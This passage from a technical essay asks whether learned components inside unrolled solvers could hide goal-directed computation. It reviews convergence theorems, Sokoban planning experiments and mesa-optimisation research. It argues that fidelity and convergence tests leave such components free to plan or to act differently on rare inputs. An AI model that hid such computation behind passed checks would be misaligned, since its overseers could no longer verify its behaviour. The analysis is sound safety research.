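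So the safeguard limits the slot's influence on the result, but not what the slot computes. In the example, the slot's output determines where the next estimate falls, but only between about 1.26 and 1.54.

The full convergence theorem needs one more condition, which Zheng and colleagues call Assumption 1. There must be a constant $\eta_c$ such that

$$\|u - z\| \le \eta_c \|v - z\|$$

in every iteration where the plain step moves. This restricts the slot's output and nothing else. A designer could enforce it on any network by shortening $u - z$ whenever it gets too long. It does mean that the slot's output has to approach the current estimate as the algorithm settles, so a slot that returned −50 forever would violate it.

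Zheng and colleagues say that their theorems place no particular requirement on the inserted networks, which can even be untrained, with random weights. That slightly overstates the case, given Assumption 1, but they report that random networks improved on ISTA at the same number of iterations. Trained networks did better. If a network passes a test equally well before and after training, passing it can't be evidence about what training put into the network.

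### Where the iterations end up

The phrase "converges to the optimum" also leaves open which objective is optimised. Zheng and colleagues let the penalty $\lambda$ change from one iteration to the next. Each new $\lambda$ must be positive and no larger than either the previous one or a constant times the distance the estimate just moved. Their first theorem shows that this distance goes to zero, so $\lambda$ does too, and the penalty disappears from the objective. Under this rule the limit minimises only the reconstruction error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|^2$, although they describe it as an optimum of the Lasso objective. In the one-dimensional example, the estimates end at 3, where the reconstruction is perfect, rather than at the Lasso solution of 2.

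This matters more when $D$ has more columns than rows, as in the problems Zheng and colleagues designed the method for. Infinitely many vectors $z$ then minimise the reconstruction error. The theorem guarantees only that the algorithm reaches one of them, and the slot can influence which one it reaches.

Let $D$ be the single row $(1\ \ 1)$ and let $x = 3$, so that any two numbers that sum to 3 are a perfect answer. Start from $(0, 0)$ with $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = \delta = 0.4$. The plain step gives $(0.8, 0.8)$. A slot that returns $(2, 0)$ in the first iteration moves the next estimate to about $(0.92, 0.72)$, and a slot that returns $(0, 2)$ moves it to $(0.72, 0.92)$. If both slots return their input unchanged from then on, every later operation shifts the two entries by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at about 0.21. One network ends at about $(1.60, 1.40)$ and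 the other at $(1.40, 1.60)$.

Both answers are perfect reconstructions, and both networks satisfy the theorem. Identical columns simplify the arithmetic, but the proof does not single out one minimiser when the columns differ either. A slot that compared the end results $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ and chose the one with the larger first entry would be doing goal-directed computation, and its goal would show in the final answer. In this case, even the weak non-agency claim fails, although the convergence guarantee holds.

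If the problem has exactly one solution and a convergence theorem proves that the network reaches it whatever the slot does, the slot can't affect the limit. The weak claim then holds for the limit without any inspection of the slot. This guarantee depends on running enough iterations.

Measurements on images suggest that slots have plenty of influence in practice. Zheng and colleagues reconstructed a standard set of test images from incomplete measurements, using a three-layer convolutional network as the slot. They scored the results in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. With one measurement for every four pixels, ISTA run to convergence scored 20.2 and the hybrid scored 27.8 after 16 iterations. With one for every two pixels, the scores were 27.6 and 32.5. Part of the gain may come from a learned final layer that turns the estimate back into an image. But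 a network whose output matched that of converged ISTA could not beat it by this much, so most of the useful behaviour here comes from departing from ISTA.

The coupling theorem allows the same freedom. In a second family of networks, Zheng and colleagues replace the two ISTA steps with learned LISTA steps whose matrices obey the coupling exactly, and leave the deep network between them. They prove that, with suitable parameters, the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer. A tester who checked only the matrices would confirm the coupling but learn nothing about what the network between them computes.

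### Keeping the fixed points of any template

Hybrid ISTA's safeguard depends on the details of the Lasso, but preserving fixed points is easy for any template. Let $T$ be one step of the template, and let $r = \|T(z) - z\|$ be the distance that this step moves the state. Define a new step

$$S(z) = T(z) + r^2 g(z),$$

where $g$ is any function at all. At a fixed point of $T$ the distance $r$ is zero, so the extra term vanishes and $S(z) = z$. Every fixed point of $T$ is therefore a fixed point of $S$.

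Can $S$ have others? If $S(z) = z$ but $r > 0$, then $z - T(z) = r^2 g(z)$. The left side has length $r$, so $r = r^2\|g(z)\|$, or $r\|g(z)\| = 1$. As long as $r\|g(z)\|$ stays below 1 there are no new fixed points. A designer can guarantee this for any network $h$ by setting

$$g(z) = \frac{h(z)}{1 + r\|h(z)\|}.$$

With this choice $S$ has exactly the fixed points of $T$, for every possible $h$.

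On the one-dimensional problem, ISTA with half the usual step size first moves from 0 to 1, and $r = 1$ for that step. The new step goes to 1.8 if $h$ returns 4 and to 0.2 if $h$ returns −4. At $z = 2$, the output of the network $h$ has no effect.

Squaring $r$ makes the correction harder to detect. Near a fixed point, $r$ is small and $r^2$ is far smaller, so if $h$ stays bounded there, the correction shrinks much faster than the template's own step. A tester who nudges the state slightly away from the solution and measures how quickly it returns will find almost exactly the template's rate. In the half-step version of ISTA, once the state is close enough to the solution, the error halves at each step with or without $h$.

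The construction doesn't restrict the internals of $h$, which could contain a planner or read state carried over from earlier calls. It also doesn't ensure that $S$ reaches a fixed point from every starting state, because for some templates a badly chosen $h$ can push the state further from one. A designer who wants that guarantee needs an additional safeguard, such as a mixing rule.

The Belief Propagation Neural Networks of Kuck and colleagues use the same principle for learned messages. The learned operator $H$ takes as input the gap $d$ between the old message and the new one computed by ordinary belief propagation. At a fixed point of the network, adding $H(d)$ to the ordinary new message gives the old message, so $d = H(d)$. If zero is the only solution to this equation, the gap is zero and the messages are also a fixed point of ordinary belief propagation. Conversely, at a fixed point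 of belief propagation the gap is zero, so $H$ returns zero and the network leaves the messages unchanged.

The condition on $H$ sounds demanding but is simple to meet. It is enough that $H$ returns zero for a zero gap and otherwise something shorter than the gap it received. For instance, with any network $h$,

$$H(d) = \|d\|\,\frac{h(d)}{1 + \|h(d)\|}$$

qualifies. So the theorem about fixed points leaves the learned message function about as free as the general construction does. On a graph with loops, belief propagation can also have several fixed points. The theorem does not determine which one the learned version reaches, and $H$ can influence that.

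If a learned version of belief propagation settled at the same fixed point as the original and computed $\ln Z$ from it in the usual way, it would make the same error. Kuck and colleagues measured a much smaller error for their network on Ising models. The difference must come from a different fixed point, an early stop, or a learned step after the messages, none of which the theorem about fixed points covers.

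### Sums and symmetries

Invariants are easier still to satisfy by construction. Suppose a slot has to return probabilities that sum to one. The designer lets an arbitrary network produce a score $a_i$ for each outcome and returns

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and it turns any other scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The check therefore always succeeds, so passing it tells us nothing about the network that produced the scores. The condition removes only one degree of freedom, so if a slot returns 64 probabilities, 63 of them can still vary.

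Requiring symmetry under renumbering excludes no internal method. Designers usually build in this symmetry by applying one shared function to every variable. The function receives that variable's own value and the values of the others as an unordered collection. Renumbering the variables then renumbers the answers, whatever the shared function is. An existing network $f$ can also be made symmetric by running it on every possible ordering of the variables, putting each answer back in the original order, and averaging. This takes too long for more than a few variables, but it works whatever method $f$ uses internally.

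The symmetry does exclude a slot that favours variable 17 because of its number, but a slot may still favour whichever variable has the largest probability or the most neighbours. Worrying goals are much more likely to refer to what a variable represents than to its number, so this exclusion provides little reassurance.

As with LISTA, the picture changes if the slot is a matrix. Suppose a slot multiplies a vector of 64 values by a 64 × 64 matrix, and the result has to respect every renumbering. Then all diagonal entries of the matrix must be equal, and so must all the others, which leaves two free numbers out of 4,096. If the slot also has to preserve the sum of the values, one number remains, and the slot can only compute

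$$z_i' = c z_i + (1 - c)\bar{z},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average. Two invariants have reduced the slot to pulling every value towards the average, or pushing it away, by a common fraction. For a deep network the same two invariants leave the shared function open. A fidelity test can therefore be nearly conclusive for one slot and nearly worthless for another, and the pass mark looks the same in both cases.

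### Every convergent optimiser has the same form

*Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory* (Martin and Furieri, 2024) gives a result that makes it harder to dismiss these constructions as contrived and to expect training to find more ordinary convergent algorithms. The paper considers algorithms that minimise a function $f$, not necessarily convex, that is bounded below and whose gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as its input. It focuses on algorithms for which the squared lengths of all updates have a finite sum, as do the squared lengths of all gradients at the points visited. The updates and gradients then go to zero, and the algorithm settles where the gradient is zero.

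They prove that these are exactly the algorithms of the form

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \nabla f(z_t) + v_t,$$

where $0 < \eta < 1/L$ and the extra terms $v_t$ have a finite sum of squares. In one direction, each step lowers $f$ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient, minus at most a fixed multiple of $\|v_t\|^2$. Adding up all the steps, the gradients can't have an infinite sum of squares unless the extra terms do. The other direction takes one line. Given any algorithm in the class with updates $u_t$, set $v_t = u_t + \eta\nabla f(z_t)$. This is the sum of two sequences with finite sums of squares, so it has one as well, and the formula reproduces the algorithm exactly.

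The template here is gradient descent, and the slot supplies $v_t$. The theorem implies that a guarantee of this kind of convergence can't distinguish between members of the class, which contains every method that converges fast enough, including any that plans. If $f$ has several local minima, $v_t$ can also determine which one the algorithm ends in. Martin and Furieri list this as a benefit, since the extra term can help the algorithm escape a bad minimum.

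Their implementation makes the division between influence and computation explicit. One network, built to be stable, sets the length of $v_t$, and convergence depends only on that length. Another network, with no restriction on its design, sets the direction and can use all past estimates, gradients and values of $f$.

They trained a version of this optimiser, adapted to gradients from small batches of data, to fit a simple classifier of handwritten digits over 50 steps. After 20 steps from new starting points, the classifier reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the best of four standard optimisers. With a different activation function from the one used in training, the figures were 86.3% and 61.1%. As the gradient shrank, the learned optimiser relied increasingly on plain gradient steps. It therefore resembled its template late in the run, when little optimisation remained, and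 differed from it early on, when the slot contributed most to performance. A learned optimiser without the guarantee reached similar accuracy, but its updates never shrank to zero and the classifier's parameters diverged. A convergence test can clearly distinguish these two optimisers, but it can't show how either computes its updates.

The theorem requires a smooth objective, so it does not apply to the Lasso, whose absolute values have a kink at zero.

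### Networks that stop after 10 to 20 layers

The $v_t$ must have a finite sum of squares, but any finite list of numbers meets that condition. An optimiser that makes arbitrary updates for its first 50 steps and then switches to gradient descent is therefore convergent in the sense of Martin and Furieri. A guarantee about the limit doesn't restrict those first 50 steps, and most unrolled networks have only 10 to 20 layers.

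On the one-dimensional problem, half-step ISTA reaches 1.998 after ten steps. With a correction network $h$ added as in the general construction above, each new estimate can fall anywhere between the previous one and 2, so the output after ten layers can be any number between 0 and 2, depending on $h$. All these networks have the same single fixed point as the template, at 2.

Some convergence theorems do bound the error at a finite depth. For the hybrid networks with learned LISTA steps, Zheng and colleagues prove that after $n$ layers

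$$\|z^{(n)} - z^*\| \le k B q^n, \qquad q = 4\mu k - 2\mu,$$

if the true signal has $k$ non-zero entries of size at most $B$ and $q$ is below 1. The coherence $\mu$ measures how hard it is to tell the dictionary's patterns apart. For 500 patterns of 250 numbers each, $\mu$ can't be smaller than about 0.045. With that value and $B = 1$, a signal with two non-zero entries gives an error bound of about two billionths after 16 layers. This is an excellent guarantee, and it leaves the slot practically no influence on the answer. With six non-zero entries the bound is 5.1, although simply returning all zeros would give an error of at most 2.45. With seven, the theorem no longer applies.

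The simulations in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* used a dictionary of this size, 16 layers, and signals with about 50 non-zero entries on average. LISTA networks perform well on such signals, but the evidence comes from measurements on sampled inputs, which leave the networks' behavior on other inputs untested.

If every layer has its own weights, a trained 16-layer network has no seventeenth layer, so the point it would converge to is undefined. A tester can still check each layer separately for the template's fixed points. But Ablin and colleagues found the match with ISTA in the deep layers, while most of the speed-up over ISTA comes from the early layers, where the estimate is still far from the solution and the theorem does not constrain them.

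A designer can recover the guarantee by running the plain template from the network's output until it converges. If the Lasso problem has a single solution, the final answer then no longer depends on the slots, apart from numerical error, and the weak claim holds for that answer. This gives up some of the time that the learned layers saved. A faster option is to check each answer against the optimality conditions of the Lasso, which takes a couple of matrix multiplications. The designer can run this check on every real query instead of relying on a sample, and fall back on ISTA whenever an answer fails.

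Belief propagation on graphs with loops has no equally good check. One more round of messages shows whether the network has stopped at a fixed point, but there may be several fixed points, and even a unique one only approximates the correct probabilities.

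## Planning found inside small repeated networks

The constructions above allow any computation inside a slot, including planning, but training might never produce a planner. Experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban make a learned planner harder to dismiss. Researchers trained a small network that repeatedly applies the same few layers, with no planning algorithm built in, and found plans inside it. However, they trained it with rewards for winning, which is not how engineers train a learned solver.

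### A small network that learned Sokoban

A Sokoban player pushes boxes around walls and onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 small levels with four boxes each, using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Solving a level earned 10 points, putting a box on a target earned 1, and every move subtracted a small amount. The networks had no built-in model of the game's rules or procedure for searching through moves.

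The best all-round design, DRC(3,3), has three layers, each of which stores 64 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers using those at the square and its eight neighbours, along with a summary of the whole board, and it applies the same weights at every square. All three layers run three times before each move, and the numbers persist from one move to the next. Apart from the summary, this is close to a message-passing network on a grid that carries a lot of state from step to step.

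It is also small. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, count 1,285,125 parameters in their copy of the network and 987,525 in a version with one layer instead of three. Each layer therefore has 148,800, about nine times as many as one matrix in the LISTA networks of Ablin and colleagues. Most of the remaining parameters turn the final state into a move. (Guez and colleagues published higher counts, some of which they later confirmed to be typographical errors.)

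After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels, while a Value Iteration Network solved 56%. The Value Iteration Network is structured around value iteration, a textbook planning algorithm, so its template already plans and Premise 1 of the argument from fidelity would be false for it. The comparison shows that a network can do well at Sokoban without a planning template, but not that such a template is a handicap, because the Value Iteration Network has far fewer parameters than DRC(3,3).

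Guez and colleagues called this planning because of how the network behaved. They looked for three signs: good results on unfamiliar levels, learning from little data, and better results with more time to compute. To test the third, they made the trained network take no action for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The extra computation improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

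They deliberately defined planning by behaviour, asking whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. This is a sensible way to measure skill, but it relies on the same inference as Premise 3, from matching behaviour to a matching mechanism. Identifying the mechanism the network used required examining its internals.

### Finding a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) on 250 million moves. It then solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them, which is close to the definition of goal-directed computation used here.

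The researchers guessed that the network might represent a plan by encoding, for each square, whether a box will leave that square later in the level and in which direction. To test this, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. Each probe used 32 numbers at one square and had only 160 weights, too few to compute a solution by itself. In the second layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same kind of probe applied to the picture of the board scored 0.31 for one direction and zero for the others. The information about future pushes therefore came from the network's computation.

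In some examples, chains of planned pushes in the decoded plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes switched to another route when the first was blocked. These examples were selected, so they are weaker evidence than the probe scores. But in 1,000 levels where the network had to wait for five steps, the decoded plan became a better prediction of the network's later actions during the wait.

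A plan that a probe can read might still have no effect on behaviour. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. They then added the probe's vectors to the network's state, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route after this change, and how often it did so when they added random vectors of similar size instead.

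| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely from one random set to the next, so the first-layer box result is not very impressive. The third-layer box result is much harder to explain unless the network acts on the plan that the probe reads.

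In another 200 levels, taking an immediate reward could block a later one. A box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto the target earned a point but sealed the corridor, with another box and target still at the far end. The network solved none of these levels when it had to move immediately, but it solved the vast majority when it had some steps to compute first. Adding the vectors for the correct plan also let it solve levels that it otherwise failed, without any extra time. So the extra time seems to help because it lets the network extend its plan far enough to include the sealed corridor.

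An even smaller network, with one recurrent layer that ran nine times before each move, gave similar results. It solved 84.9% of unseen levels. Extra time helped it solve only 0.8% more of the medium-difficulty levels, but probes could decode its plans, and changing those plans redirected the agent. Of the networks in these experiments, this one is the closest to an unrolled solver that calls one learned slot repeatedly. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested a single layer that runs only once per move. Its decoded plans were good for the near future but poor further ahead.

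### How the network builds its plan

The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied had trained for longer, on about two billion moves, and solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted pushes 50 moves ahead at least 90% of the time. They also tried changing the network's plans on difficult standard levels instead of purpose-built ones. Arbitrary changes to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box. The network often did not adopt changes that would have made the level unsolvable.

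Six extra steps at the start raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, in line with the earlier result. The network also gained extra time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each move lowered its score. Giving it six extra steps before its first move removed about 75% of the circles at the start of levels. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the network's next 30 or more moves were unchanged in at least 60% of levels. A slot could gain time this way in a solver that runs until its state stops changing, but not in one with a fixed number of layers.

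They compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps extending the most promising partial solution. If the network worked like A*, levels that need a longer A* search should also need more thinking steps from the network. They found no such correlation, which suggests that the network works differently from A*.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans, evaluating where each leads and choosing the best. They couldn't find any place where the network stored the value of a plan, and at this stage they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense.

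A later analysis of the same network makes that conclusion less convincing. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights directly. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one output number for every square on the board. The paper identified 59 of the 96 channels as holding planned movements. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

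The plan forms in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board mark the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each route by a square or so at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative values. The same extension weights carry these back along a route, which weakens it and lets an alternative grow.
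4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested this account by changing values and connections inside the network. In one level, a route ran into a wall, and the network normally backed up and found another. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the planned route went through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the competing channels left both routes active. After they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had been trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Four other networks trained from different random starts had the same kinds of weights.

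The network relied on state carried over from earlier steps. The researchers erased what a channel had stored on the previous step but let it respond normally to the current board. Doing this to the 59 movement channels cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels' stored state cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the movement channels. Some movement channels store pushes planned for much later, so that one box can cross a square in one direction now and another can cross it in a different direction later. The account is still incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

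The network seems to meet the definition of goal-directed computation, because it selects moves for where they lead, even if it doesn't calculate a score for each complete plan. It represents where boxes would go, keeps routes that reach a target, and drops routes that hit a wall. Its ranking of routes is crude. The strength of a route behaves a little like a value, but it doesn't fall as the route gets longer, even though every extra move loses points. The network tends to choose short routes mainly because a short route joins up first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

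They go further and call the network an agentic *mesa-optimiser*. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a learned system that itself optimises for some objective, which may differ from the one used in training. In this case the difference is harmless. The reward penalises every move, whereas the network's route strengths do not depend on route length. On most levels the two lead to the same choice, so comparing moves would seldom reveal the difference.

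### Optimisation inside networks trained to predict

Networks trained only to predict are closer to an inference network than game-playing networks are, because an inference network learns from correct answers rather than from rewards for winning. Some prediction networks may carry out an optimisation of their own. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a Transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence learns to fit a small model to the items it has already received and use that model to predict.

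Suppose every item is roughly a fixed matrix $W$ times the one before it, so that $e_{i+1} \approx W e_i$. The network doesn't know $W$, but it can estimate it by lowering the squared error on the sequence so far:

$$L_t(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i<t} \|e_{i+1} - W e_i\|^2 .$$

One step of gradient descent from $W = 0$, with step size $\eta$, gives $W = \eta \sum_{i<t} e_{i+1} e_i^\top$. The prediction for the next item is then

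$$W e_t = \eta \sum_{i<t} e_{i+1}\,(e_i^\top e_t).$$

This prediction is a weighted sum of earlier items, in which an item counts for more if the one before it resembles the current item. Linear attention, the simplest form of the operation a Transformer uses to combine earlier items, can compute exactly this sum. For the sequence 1, 2, 4 and $\eta = 0.2$, the step gives $W = 0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, and the prediction is 8.

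A network that can do this won't necessarily learn to do it in training. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the data, training does produce one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem of this kind. It also proves that this procedure recovers the true pattern in the data only under a stronger condition, and that in general the trained network does not perform plain gradient descent. Training on prediction can therefore produce an internal optimisation step, but this has been proven only in narrow cases.

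Even in those cases, the step chooses $W$ to fit items that have already arrived, which doesn't amount to a goal about the world. Suppose someone acts on the prediction, so that predicting 8 leads to one future and predicting 9 to another. The formula still gives 8, because neither future appears in it. The step resembles ISTA in this respect. The Sokoban network is different because a push's effect on later pushes helps determine whether the network makes it. Taufeeque and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that regression within a sequence isn't agentic behaviour.

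A network that has fitted a model to a sequence has one ingredient of planning, since it could in principle use the model to look ahead. To plan, it would also have to generate candidate outputs, work out what follows from each, and choose between them by their consequences. Neither the gradient step nor the proof about it includes any of these steps.

### How far this applies to learned solvers

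The Sokoban results are strong evidence that a small component, applied many times, can contain a working planner that nobody designed. A designer can't dismiss this possibility just because a slot has only 150,000 parameters, although theoretical limits apply to networks that are much smaller or keep less state.

The Sokoban results are much weaker evidence about what training on inference problems produces. In Sokoban, a network that looks ahead earns more reward, because a single careless push can lose the level. A learned message function is instead trained on the error in its answers, and a good local correction is often enough to reduce that error. This difference matters a great deal, and the Sokoban experiments did not compare the two training signals. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but those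 agents learned from reward too. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The training in the prediction experiments is closer to that of an inference network, but these experiments found a fitting procedure with no plan. Together, the two sets of results don't show that training on prediction or inference leads to planning.

None of these experiments examined a learned component inside an unrolled solver or a learned version of belief propagation, and the results on such networks described earlier can't establish whether a deep learned component plans.

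Bush and colleagues' method could in principle be applied to such a slot, but it would need a different standard of proof. In Sokoban, a probe that predicts pushes 50 moves ahead is informative because the picture of the board barely reveals those pushes. In a solver that converges, the current state already predicts the final state. Half-step ISTA passes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on its way to 2, and anyone who knows that the remaining distance halves each time can calculate the end result from two successive estimates. Finding the final answer inside a slot with a probe would therefore show very little. The researcher would have to change only the slot's representation of where a message leads and see whether the slot then sends a different message.

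Choosing what to probe for would also be harder. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the Sokoban network stores its plan as a list of moves to make one step from now, two steps from now, and so on. Probes for that list read the network's state for the whole board and had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. A researcher who had tested only this hypothesis might have concluded that the network had no plan. Sokoban's squares and pushes suggest what a plan might represent, but a vector stored at a node of a factor graph gives far fewer clues.

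## When a slot is too small to hold goal-directed computation

A planner needs enough memory to hold the options it compares and enough operations to work out their consequences. If a slot has too little of either, it cannot contain a planner, and we can establish the strong non-agency claim without looking inside it. To make this argument, we need to know how much memory and how many operations the slot has, and the minimum a planner requires.

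Designers can usually calculate a slot's capacity, but the minimum capacity that goal-directed computation needs is harder to establish, because such computation can be tiny. The slot that computed soft-thresholding by trying 1, 2 and 3 and keeping the value with the lowest objective used fewer than twenty arithmetic operations. A capacity bound can therefore exclude every kind of goal-directed computation only in very small or very rigid slots. In larger slots it can exclude particular kinds, such as a planner that simulates the rest of the solver exactly.

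### Counting parameters

Learned parameters are the easiest thing to count. Ablin and colleagues give formulas for their number in three networks with $T$ layers and a dictionary of size $n \times m$. In coupled LISTA, each layer has one learned matrix, which determines the layer's other matrix.

| Network | Learned numbers | 10 × 20 dictionary, 20 layers | 64 × 256 dictionary, 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
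| Step-LISTA | $T$ | 20 | 20 |
| ALISTA | $2T$ | 40 | 40 |
| Coupled LISTA | $(nm + 2)T$ | 4,040 | 327,720 |

Some designers replace soft-thresholding with a learned image denoiser, which makes the slot much bigger. In a convolutional denoiser with 17 layers, 64 channels and 3 × 3 filters, each of the 15 middle layers has $64 \times 64 \times 9 = 36{,}864$ weights, and the whole network has about 554,000.

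The strong claim is easy to establish for Step-LISTA and ALISTA. After training, their slots hold constants, which are the same for every input and so can't select an output based on its consequences. This would be just as true of a million constants, so the argument depends more on the form of the slot than on the number of constants.

Coupled LISTA shows that parameter count can be misleading. With the larger dictionary, it has more than twice as many parameters as one layer of the Sokoban network, which did plan. But each LISTA layer only multiplies, subtracts and thresholds once, so a single layer cannot compare outcomes. The Sokoban network applies its layers repeatedly and keeps a large state between moves, and the parameter count reflects neither. Twenty LISTA layers still form a deep network, so a careful argument has to cover the whole stack, and the coupling theorem helps only with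 the late layers.

### How much a slot can store

A slot with few parameters can't store much information about the world. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small Transformers can store by training them on random sequences. Random data have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict a training sequence better than chance only by memorizing it. They calculated how many fewer bits it takes to encode the training data with the model than without it. As the dataset grows, this saving rises and then levels off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

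Models that use 16-bit numbers stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and models that use 32-bit numbers stored 3.83, so training made almost no use of the extra precision. At about 3.6 bits per parameter, a slot with 1,000 parameters would store 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes, enough for a short paragraph of plain text. This is an extrapolation, since the smallest model in the paper's table has 80,400 parameters.

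The figure also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small Transformers that learned random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the range in earlier work, and the lower end comes from models that learned made-up facts. At these rates, the 1,000-parameter slot would hold about 800 to 4,000 bits.

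A safety argument depends on the most that a slot could hold, but these experiments measure what particular training runs put in. The difference can be large. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of weights that engineers add to a pretrained model. For one model with the largest dataset, the measured storage, which counts only memorised sequences, was zero. The adapter had still learned the overall statistics of the data, so encoding random sequences it had never seen took about 840 bits, down from 1,068.

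A slot's parameters cannot hold more information than the number of bits used to store them. For 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each, the limit is 32,000 bits, or 4,000 bytes. Storing each parameter in 8 bits reduces the limit to 1,000 bytes.

A limit of a few thousand bytes rules out a slot that carries a detailed model of its users or their computer systems, but not one that behaves differently on one rare input, since recognising a particular 64-bit pattern takes only about 64 bits of storage. The limit also doesn't restrict what the slot can read. In the main experiments of Ablin and colleagues, the signal has 64 numbers and the estimate has 256. A slot that received both as 32-bit numbers would get 10,240 bits in every call, almost three times the 3,600 bits it might store. The Sokoban network likewise didn't need to memorise levels, because it received the board as input.

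The storage limit is therefore most useful when the inputs contain little that a goal could be about. The messages in an error-correcting decoder, for example, describe only how likely each bit is to be a 1. By contrast, the inputs to an estimator like LawZero's would have to describe proposed actions and their circumstances, so a slot would not need to store that description itself.

### How much a slot can compute in one call

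A feed-forward slot with 1,000 weights, each used once, performs about 1,000 multiplications per call. One ISTA step with a 64 × 256 dictionary takes 32,768 multiplications by the usual method, or about half that if the estimate is nearly all zeros. The slot therefore can't simulate even one step of its template by that method. It also can't compare two candidate outputs by running the solver ten steps ahead from each, which would take about 655,000 multiplications.

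A network that reuses its weights can perform far more operations than it has weights. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filters at every pixel. On a 256 × 256-pixel image, the denoiser with 554,000 parameters performs about 36 billion multiplications per call. Even a convolutional slot with 1,000 parameters would perform about 65 million, a hundred times as many as the two simulated runs of ISTA take.

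A planner may also be able to predict outcomes without simulating them, using less computation. In the half-step ISTA example, two successive estimates determine the final answer, so a slot could predict it with three arithmetic operations. To rule this out, a designer would have to show that no prediction requiring so little computation is good enough to guide a choice, which depends on the problem as much as on the slot. An operation count is therefore convincing evidence that a slot can't hold a specific planner described in detail, but much weaker evidence that it can't hold any planner.

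### What repetition and carried state add

A slot that runs many times and keeps information between calls can spread a long computation over those calls. In principle, even a very small network can then run any program. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved this for networks whose units repeatedly take a weighted sum of all the units' values and pass it through a simple fixed function. About 1,000 such units are enough for a universal machine, one that can run whatever program it receives.

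It may seem strange that 1,000 units could be enough, since a program may need unlimited memory. The memory can sit in the digits of the units' values. Suppose a unit has to remember a stack of bits $b_1, b_2, b_3, \ldots$ with $b_1$ on top. The network can store the stack as one number,

$$q = \sum_i \frac{2b_i + 1}{4^i}.$$

The network encodes a stack with 1 on top and 0 below it as $q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125$. It performs each stack operation by computing a weighted sum and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1. To read the top bit, it computes $4q - 2 = 1.25$, which clips to 1. To remove that bit, it computes $4q - 3 = 0.25$, which represents the stack that contains only 0. To put a 1 back on top, it computes $q/4 + 3/4$ with $q = 0.25$, which gives 0.8125 again.

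This trick needs numbers of unlimited precision. A 32-bit number has 24 significant bits, so it could hold only about 12 stack entries this way. A real slot with a fixed amount of carried state has finitely many possible states, so strictly speaking it isn't universal. But the same is true of a laptop, and 64 carried numbers of 32 bits allow $2^{2048}$ states.

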